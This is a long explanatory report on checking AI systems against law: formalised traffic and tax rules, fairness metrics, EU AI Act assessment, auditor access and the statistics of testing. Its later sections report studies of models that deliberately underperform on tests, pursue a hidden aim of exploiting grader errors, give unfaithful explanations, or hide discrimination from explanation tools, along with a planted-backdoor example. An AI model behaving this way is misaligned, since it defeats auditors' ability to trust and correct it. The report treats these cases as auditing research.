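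*Catala* (2021) reports that its programming language can express complex sections of the American tax code and the French family benefits calculation. An auditor can compare a Catala program with the statute clause by clause. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) notes that Catala helped uncover a bug in the software of France's family benefits office.

Heydari and Leowald cite a test in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid, but *Law And Order* (2026), which is about translating tax law, warns that a well-formed program may encode a different rule from the statute. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a project in which language models formalised the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most failures came from choosing which facts a rule should mention and in how much detail, and few came from errors of logic.

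Once a statute has been correctly translated into code, a verifier can compare a network with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this to prove that their tax network stays within $1.90 of the federal schedule.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt, a feature of legal language that philosophers call open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Judges settle the doubtful cases one at a time, and legislators often choose words such as "reasonable" to let them do so.

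To write a ban on vehicles in a park as a formula, a programmer has to decide in advance what counts as a vehicle. If the programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the ban covers ambulances and electric wheelchairs but not horse-drawn carriages. A verifier might then prove that a delivery robot's planner never sends a vehicle into the park, but the proof would hold only for the programmer's definition, and a court could later adopt a different one.

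### How much distance is "large enough"?

The German road traffic regulations require drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has turned this rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at different times. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, first collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary. They then restated each rule in precise German or English that a lawyer could check, defined its terms mathematically, and combined them into a formula. Slightly simplified, the result is

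G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in ⇒ gap > d_safe )

At all times (G), if another car is in the same lane and in front, and has not cut in during the last three seconds, the gap must exceed

d_safe = v²/(2b) − v₀²/(2b₀) + v·t

Here v and v₀ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b and b₀ are their maximum braking decelerations, and t is the rear car's reaction time. The first two terms are the braking distances of the two cars, and the last is the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake.

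The statute contains none of the numbers used in this formula. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared for the rear car and 10.5 for the front one. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. A later paper from the same group uses a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared for the rear car. With the same speeds and the same braking for the front car, the safe distance is 44 metres. The rule of thumb for German drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 metres.

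The formula also changes "generally" to "always", apart from the exception for cars that cut in. Other rules lose more of their meaning when written as formulas. The law bans hard braking without a reason, and the formula limits braking to 2 metres per second squared when no vehicle is ahead. It covers only vehicles, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty motorway would violate it. The law also forbids drivers to hinder others more than the circumstances require. One of the formulas based on this duty requires drivers without a slow car ahead to stay within 54 km/h of the permitted or recommended speed.

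Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, even though the researchers assumed a very short reaction time for a human driver, which reduces the distance required. About 78% obeyed the rule on maximum speed, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but the recordings included no situations in which drivers might break them.

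Rules for junctions are harder to formalize. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give each road sign a priority number, so that a car with priority 5 goes before a car with priority 2. Their rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and signals from police officers, and they assume nothing blocks the view. In some countries, the law doesn't determine who goes first when cars reach every side of an unmarked junction at once.

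### A legal plan from an unverified network

These formulas describe the movements of cars, so a program can check any planned path against them without knowing how the planner works. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) does this for plans from a language model. GPT-4o reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". For each action, a program computes all the states the car could reach while carrying it out, avoiding other cars and obeying the rules on distance, braking and speed. If no such states remain at some point in the planning period, the program rejects the action and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre.

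In one test, the car approached traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second with an instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first two suggestions were unsafe. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe but not legal. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance by braking gently, and the program treated hard braking as unjustified except in an emergency manoeuvre. A judge would probably accept keeping a safe distance as a good reason to brake hard. The group's earlier formula allowed hard braking once a driver had lost the safe distance, so the group has written two different formulas for the same legal rule.

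Lin and colleagues also compared their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, in simulations of three kinds of busy motorway. The ranges in the table cover all three kinds of motorway.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation (of 30) | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8.0–12.3 | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, checking collisions only | 100% | 13.1–16.5 | 86–114 m |
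| SanDRA, checking collisions and rules | 100% | 20.2–20.9 | 70–86 m |

Even with the full check, the car was breaking at least one rule in about a third of the steps. Most simulations started with the cars too close together, and the car was emergency braking in about a quarter of the steps.

These checks don't prove anything about GPT-4o. Each one covers a single plan in a single situation, and assumes that the sensor readings are correct and other drivers stay within certain limits. To prove that a network outputs only legal plans, a verifier would have to cover every situation the network could encounter. If the network's input comes from a camera, nobody can write down the full set of situations, for the same reason that nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

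Monitoring can still show how often existing systems break the law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues monitored 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. Of these, 85% crossed lane markings illegally and more than half failed to give way. The 15 scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday driving.

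Jian and colleagues used a language model to derive the requirements from 310 legal provisions, rather than writing temporal logic by hand. In a separate test, they compared the model's lists of required and forbidden behaviour with lists drawn up by hand. Agreement, measured by shared words, was 73% for required behaviour and 77% for forbidden behaviour. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported on the road, but a monitor can miss violations if its list of requirements is incomplete.

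### Four definitions of fairness

Traffic rules have too few numbers, whereas discrimination law has too many candidate formulas. Suppose that a bank's network flags applicants who it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fair treatment:

- **Demographic parity:** the network flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the groups have the same false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of reliable applicants who get flagged, and the same false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of defaulters who don't.
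- **Calibration:** a given score means the same probability of default in every group. For a yes-or-no flag, the counterpart is an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged applicants who would really default.
- **Individual fairness:** two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same answer.

Demographic parity has the longest history in American law. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as a likely choice for courts, because comparing selection rates goes back to the four-fifths rule of 1978. Under that rule, a group's selection rate counts as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

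No network can satisfy all these definitions in general. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that two of them conflict whenever groups have different base rates, meaning different shares p of people who default. Take a group of N applicants. The network flags p(1 − FNR)N defaulters. They make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so the number of reliable applicants flagged is p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N reliable applicants in the group gives

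FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable applicants flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
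| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet a reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be refused as one from the other group. More training can't remove this conflict unless the network stops flagging any reliable applicants. If a specification required equal PPV and equal error rates for these two groups, a sound verifier could never prove that a network making such mistakes meets it.

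Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR are equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false-positive rate is 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

A bank could equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score in which a common threshold of 0.50 produces false-positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9% and makes the false-negative rates nearly equal too. But nobody in the first group is better off, and the second group's PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%, as Chouldechova's identity implies. Two people from different groups who both score 0.40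 now get different decisions because of their group, which violates individual fairness.

Equal error rates can also be a misleading measure of how a group fares. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the false-positive rate depends on the mix of risks in a group. If another 500 reliable people from group A applied and the network flagged none of them, the group's false-positive rate would halve to 0.10, but the bank would still refuse the same 100 reliable applicants.

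### Proving individual fairness

Fairness definitions that compare groups involve probabilities, so a verifier needs a model of the population as well as the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several methods for checking these definitions, including one that uses branch and bound to compute bounds on the probabilities. If the applicants come to differ from the modelled population, the proof no longer covers them.

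Individual fairness needs no population. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write it as

for all x, s₁, s₂: f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂)

where s is the protected attribute and x is everything else. Like monotonicity, it compares two runs of the same network. It also has to hold for every possible applicant, which is why *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) rejects verifiers of local robustness for this purpose and encodes the network as a mixed-integer program.

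Ordinary networks do badly on this test. Zhang and Sun cite a 2023 study by Biswas and Rajan, whose verifier Fairify examined 25 classifiers for three tasks. It found counterexamples for 19 and reached no verdict on the other 6. A single pair of applicants is enough for a network to fail, even an impossible pair such as two 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience. The result therefore shows that training alone doesn't produce the property, but not how many real people the networks would treat unfairly.

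Zhang and Sun build fairness into training. They start with weights close to zero, use a verifier to prove that this almost useless network is fair, and then allow only updates that provably keep it fair. To protect the sensitive attribute during these updates, they use randomised response, a survey technique that deliberately makes some recorded answers random. They report that the resulting networks are accurate and that training them takes much less computation than certified training.

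The bank could pass the test more easily by removing sex from the inputs, because f would then no longer depend on s and individual fairness would hold automatically. But the network could still refuse people who work part-time, and in many countries most of them are women, so the bank could lose in court even though the proof was valid.

### What a court asks that a metric leaves out

The court case would probably be about indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Under EU law, the practice is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) therefore calls the ban closer to a standard than to a rule. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) concludes that a court may find discrimination in a system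 that passes a fairness metric, or accept a system that fails it. The bank might justify refusing part-time workers by showing that they default more often. The judge would then have to decide whether that makes the refusal necessary, and a formula could at most record that decision.

The American doctrine of disparate impact has similar steps. As *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) explains, a firm can defend a practice as a business necessity but can still lose if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some courts and regulators ask for an alternative that is "equally effective", and others for one that is "approximately equally effective".

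Even if everybody agreed on the wording, verifying the bank's network could not settle this question. An ordinary specification covers all inputs to one network, whereas the legal test also concerns networks that the bank could have trained but didn't. Many networks with different weights can be equally accurate, and some of them may refuse fewer part-time workers. The plaintiff can show that an alternative exists by producing one such network, but the bank can't examine every possible network to show that none exists. A network may also appear fairer only because of chance patterns in the training data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites a warning about "D-hacking", in which firms report gains in fairness on their training data that disappear on new applicants.

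A proved metric is still useful evidence. If a bank proves that its network never uses sex, it has answered the accusation that it treats men and women differently when their finances are the same. A regulator can use a measured gap in refusal rates to decide where to look for indirect discrimination. Duties to document and explain such systems are separate.

### Does formalising law clarify it or distort it?

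Maierhofer and colleagues, who support formalising traffic rules, suggest that the rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. That reason may no longer apply, since an automated car records what happened around it. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, add that many carmakers' software already contains traffic rules, but implicitly and scattered over many components. They want developers to state the rules explicitly in one place. Somebody has to decide how closely an automated car follows the one ahead, and a published formula at least lets lawyers and regulators object to the choice.

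Formalising a law can also expose faults in it. Writing the child benefit rules in Catala exposed a case in which two exceptions conflicted, and *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) looks for such faults in the American tax code. The language models in that study produced a usable first draft of the formalisation, with many errors, but failed to apply complex rules themselves.

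Heydari and Leowald go further and expect the penumbra to shrink as courts decide more cases. They rely on the philosopher John Horty's view that a precedent ranks the reasons on each side. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because their speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun. A later court must then ban a fast motor scooter too, and it can't ban a child's tricycle, which poses no such danger. An ambulance involves a reason no court has weighed, so the next judge can decide either way. Programmers could encode the ranking and update it after each judgment.

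Others object that a formula captures the wrong thing. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that judges' political theories and even prejudices had shaped the law more than logic had. Ronald Dworkin argued that law consists of interpretations that justify legal practice as a whole, so a list of rules omits the principles behind them. Heydari and Leowald answer that rules can be written down whatever their origin, and that principles can guide the person who writes them. Their approach works best for settled rules. For disputed questions, they promise only to check that an argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the last, so people can still disagree about its premises.

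The disagreement matters less where the law already consists of numbers, as most tax law does. A legislature could enact the following-distance formula along with its reaction time and braking limits, so that checking a planned path against the formula would mean checking it against the law. Enacting a definition of "vehicle" would make the park rule just as easy to check, but it would give a judge much less discretion to allow the ambulance in.

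## What evidence do AI laws and their inspectors accept?

AI laws leave officials at least as much discretion as the ban on vehicles in the park. They require companies to manage risks, keep records and test their systems, and they describe the required result with words such as "appropriate". They rarely require proof that a network obeys a rule. The most detailed of these laws, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether people can repay a loan, so the bank's credit-score network would be high-risk if the bank used it in the EU.

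### What a provider has to show

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The provider must identify the system's known and foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

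A bank that removes sex from its network's inputs still needs to know the applicants' sex to find out whether the network refuses more women. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets conditions for such checks when they use ethnicity, health or other data that EU privacy law protects more strictly. For example, the provider may use the data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

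The provider then writes technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, including the main design choices, the origin of the data, the test methods and the signed test reports. Under Article 15, in the European Commission's online edition, the system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must declare the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article requires measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, only "where appropriate". A provider may also achieve robustness outside the network, for instance with a backup system.

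A proof that more income never hurts an applicant would be good evidence under these rules. But the bank doesn't have to supply one, and a well-documented set of tests may satisfy an inspector just as well.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Often the provider does this itself. Other cases involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

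| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

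Machinery now follows its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028, and aviation has separate rules too.

Article 43 prescribes internal control for the bank's network. Under Annex VI, the bank checks its own quality management system, examines its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. No outsider has to examine the network before the bank uses it on applicants. A notified body working under Annex VII also mainly examines the quality management system and the documentation, though it can ask for more tests or run them itself.

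### Standards that arrive late

Since "appropriate" is vague, the Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail. The European Commission requests these from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if the text reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means inspectors must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

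The first of these standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is apparently still the only one. A bank that follows it gains a presumption that its organisation is in order, but not that its network is accurate.

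In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC released drafts of three more standards for comment, *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging. It plans to publish *prEN 18282* in January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1* in May 2027. To save time, the organisations decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if its first round of comments goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that any comments from that round are then held for the next version, so a standard could take effect with known faults.

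Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates, citing late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. It entered into force six days before the first original deadline. As of late 2026, the Act therefore does not yet require anyone to complete a conformity assessment for a high-risk system. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

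### Should the law set a failure rate?

The Act sets no numerical limit on any system's failure rate. The provider chooses the measure and the threshold, so it can pick a threshold its network already meets. A fixed number would prevent this and let an inspector reject a bad system without arguing about what "appropriate" means. Aviation regulators already use such a number for catastrophic failures.

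A single acceptable error rate for all AI systems would make little sense, however. A network that is wrong once in a thousand decisions makes 10,000 mistakes a year on ten million loan applications. If a hospital uses it 500 times a year, it makes about one mistake every two years, but that mistake may do more harm than a wrong loan decision. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for duties that depend on how severe and how uncertain a risk is, similar to the "reasonably practicable" test in safety law.

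For some systems, nobody can measure the error rate. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so it can count the borrowers who default but not the reliable applicants it refused. Even when every error is eventually discovered, the rate depends on the test cases, and a provider can lower it by leaving out the hard ones.

These objections are weaker against limits set separately for each use. An authority could set a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors, measured on pictures that it collects and keeps secret. It would still need a statistical method for inferring the true rate from a limited number of tests. Article 15 requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

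### Reasons for a refusal

Some older laws bear more directly on unreadable weights, because they require a company to tell people why it decided against them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

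The Court held that the customer may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

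Under this ruling, the bank could not answer a refused applicant by printing the formulas of its three hidden neurons, but it could explain what would have changed the result. The applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 93 (in thousands) scored 92.7856 and needed 92.79. The applicant would have passed with savings about 4.4 units of currency higher, or with an income about 920 lower. Both explanations are true, but only the one about income reveals that the network is faulty, and the ruling does not settle which the bank would have to give.

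American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, stated that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. The bureau has withdrawn much of its guidance on consumer law since 2025, but the statute itself imposes the duty.

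### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

European and American law both call for the reasons that actually affected the decision. A simple scorecard awards separate points for income and savings and adds them up, so the lender can look up where an applicant lost points. In a neural network, the effect of income can depend on savings, so there are no separate points to look up, and lenders compute an explanation afterwards.

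A popular method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. It starts with a reference applicant's data, replaces each item in turn with the applicant's own, and records how the score changes. It then averages each item's effect over every possible order of replacement. Suppose that the score is the larger of income and savings, and that the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 50. The bank compares this applicant's score of 60 with an approved applicant's score of 100.

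| Reference applicant | Effect of income | Effect of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income 100, savings 20 | −40 | 0 |
| Income 20, savings 100 | +5 | −45 |
| Income 100, savings 100 | −20 | −20 |

In the second row, changing income first leaves the score at 100, and changing savings then lowers it to 60. In the other order, changing savings lowers the score to 50, and changing income then raises it to 60. Averaged over the two orders, the effect is −45 for savings and +5 for income. All three rows are correct, yet the principal reason for the same refusal is income in the first, savings in the second and both equally in the third. Each row answers a slightly different question, and the network's calculation provides no basis for choosing among them.

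A company can also exploit how these methods work. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model on artificial inputs that often don't resemble data about real people. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that recognised such inputs. The classifiers used race or sex to classify real people but a harmless feature to classify the artificial inputs, and the explanations often named the harmless feature. An inspector who saw only the explanations could have approved a discriminatory system.

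A language model's explanation of its answer may not match the calculation that produced it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One group of signals estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school.

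Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Explanations that researchers extract from a network can also fail, and most of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked did.

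The law's demands may also conflict. The only complete account of what a network did is its arithmetic, which the Court rejected as too hard to understand. A lender has to explain only one decision, though, not the whole network. A statement such as "with 4.4 more in savings you would have got the loan" is short, and anyone with access to the network can check it. But it describes how the result would have changed, and may hide why the network behaves that way.

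### What inspectors can see

Every verifier described so far needs a network's weights, so an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs can test the network but can't run those verifiers. The kinds of evidence inspectors can produce themselves therefore depend on whether they may demand the weights.

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors of products already on sale, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. For a bank's credit network, the inspector will normally be the country's financial supervisor. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and document checks have proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights, but an authority could argue that they fall under its general powers over products, which extend to embedded software. Annex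 VII explicitly lets a notified body see the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed.

This order suits written programs, because inspectors can answer many questions from documents and tests, and the rest from the code. With a network, the source code is the least informative part, because it stays the same whatever the network has learned.

In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that testing a model only from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, study its internal signals, and retrain it to check for hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see training data, internal test results and records of how the company developed the model, because these show where to look for problems.

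Suppose a supplier has planted a fault that makes a network approve any applicant with an income of exactly 42,170 and savings of exactly 13,906. If both amounts are whole numbers up to 100,000, there are ten billion possible pairs, so ten million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. If the network is small and its weights are available, a verifier might find the pair or prove that none exists.

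A 2025 experiment supports Casper and colleagues. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in how other models grade answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights did.

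Later work is less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 on a similar game, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests. Outside testing failed when these models convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that read internal signals did better but were also unreliable. Retraining on a single correct example brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it could produce false accusations. The test by Goworek and colleagues was also discouraging, because GPT-6 Astra could often identify a poisoned model but never explain it.

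Companies object that anyone who receives the weights could leak or steal them. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises or through software that runs their analysis without releasing the weights, much as financial auditors already handle confidential accounts. The dispute is now more about how much access auditors should get. In January 2026 Jacob Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. They proposed three levels of access, the highest of which includes the weights and comprehensive information about the model.

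### Powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission can evaluate the models itself, ask providers for information, tell them to correct faults and penalise them. It can evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a large-scale risk. It can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

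The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office added powers over many applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order the company to explain such a system and give access to it. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts. A company that refuses to comply with a formal decision can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers are strong, but inspectors still have to work out what a network with perhaps a trillion weights will do.

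### Outside auditors in the United States

The United States has no comparable statute and relies on voluntary promises. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an external auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

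The accord set no dates, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will design its own controls and write the standards that the auditors assess them against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

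## How much can testing establish where proof is out of reach?

An auditor who can't get a network's weights can still run the network many times and count its mistakes. So can a developer whose network is too large for any verifier. Such a test can establish an upper limit on the network's failure rate, though it can't prove that the network never fails.

### Three divided by the number of trials

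Suppose that a network fails in a share p of the situations it meets. If trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, any failure rate above

3/n

would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit on p.

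The safety case for automatic braking included the claim that a network detects 99.9% of pedestrians. A test on 3,000 independent pictures would support this claim if the network missed no pedestrians. With 50,000 pictures, the test would still support it if the network missed up to 38.

By the same rule, supporting a claim that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that even a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the target is not excessive.

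They reach much the same limit by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also concluded in 1993 that testing software to such levels of reliability was impractical.

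Repairs make reliability harder to establish by testing. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, after 40 repairs the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 repairs it was 70 times, because the remaining faults were increasingly rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and after a network is retrained, the count of failure-free trials has to restart from zero.

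### Why written code depends less on tests

Aircraft fly with software that was written rather than trained, and nobody has run it through 340,000 years of testing. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation guidelines deliberately set no failure probabilities for software and rely on disciplined development instead. Engineers can also inspect the code, as they can with the one-line loan program.

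Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a development method's record or a proof was enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project therefore still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Proofs can contain errors or rest on a model that doesn't match the real world. Even for hand-written code, then, these kinds of evidence only partly make up for the limits of testing. They help less with a large trained network, because reviewers can't read its weights as they would read code, and verifiers can't cover all its inputs.

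Pai expects aviation regulators to require failure probabilities for trained networks. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so the element of chance lies in which inputs arrive:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

Some reliability targets are modest enough to test. In Pai's example, a camera and a network warn pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are also looking out of the window, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the network component is allowed a failure probability of up to 2 in 10,000 per flight. About 15,000 independent trials without a failure would support that figure. But the twelve pictures the network examines as the aircraft approaches a sign don't count as twelve independent trials, because they show the same sign in the same light.

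### A statistical certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that an inspector could produce without access to the weights. In the first stage, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability δ, a number that current AI laws don't supply, and the range of input changes ε that the network must tolerate. In the second, a sampling method called RoMA estimates the failure probability. For a given picture, it works as follows:

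- It makes many copies of the picture with random changes no larger than ε.
- It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
- It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a power transformation and tests again.
- It calculates how much of the fitted curve lies above the score at which a wrong answer counts as a failure.

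A companion method, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures from one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin of error.

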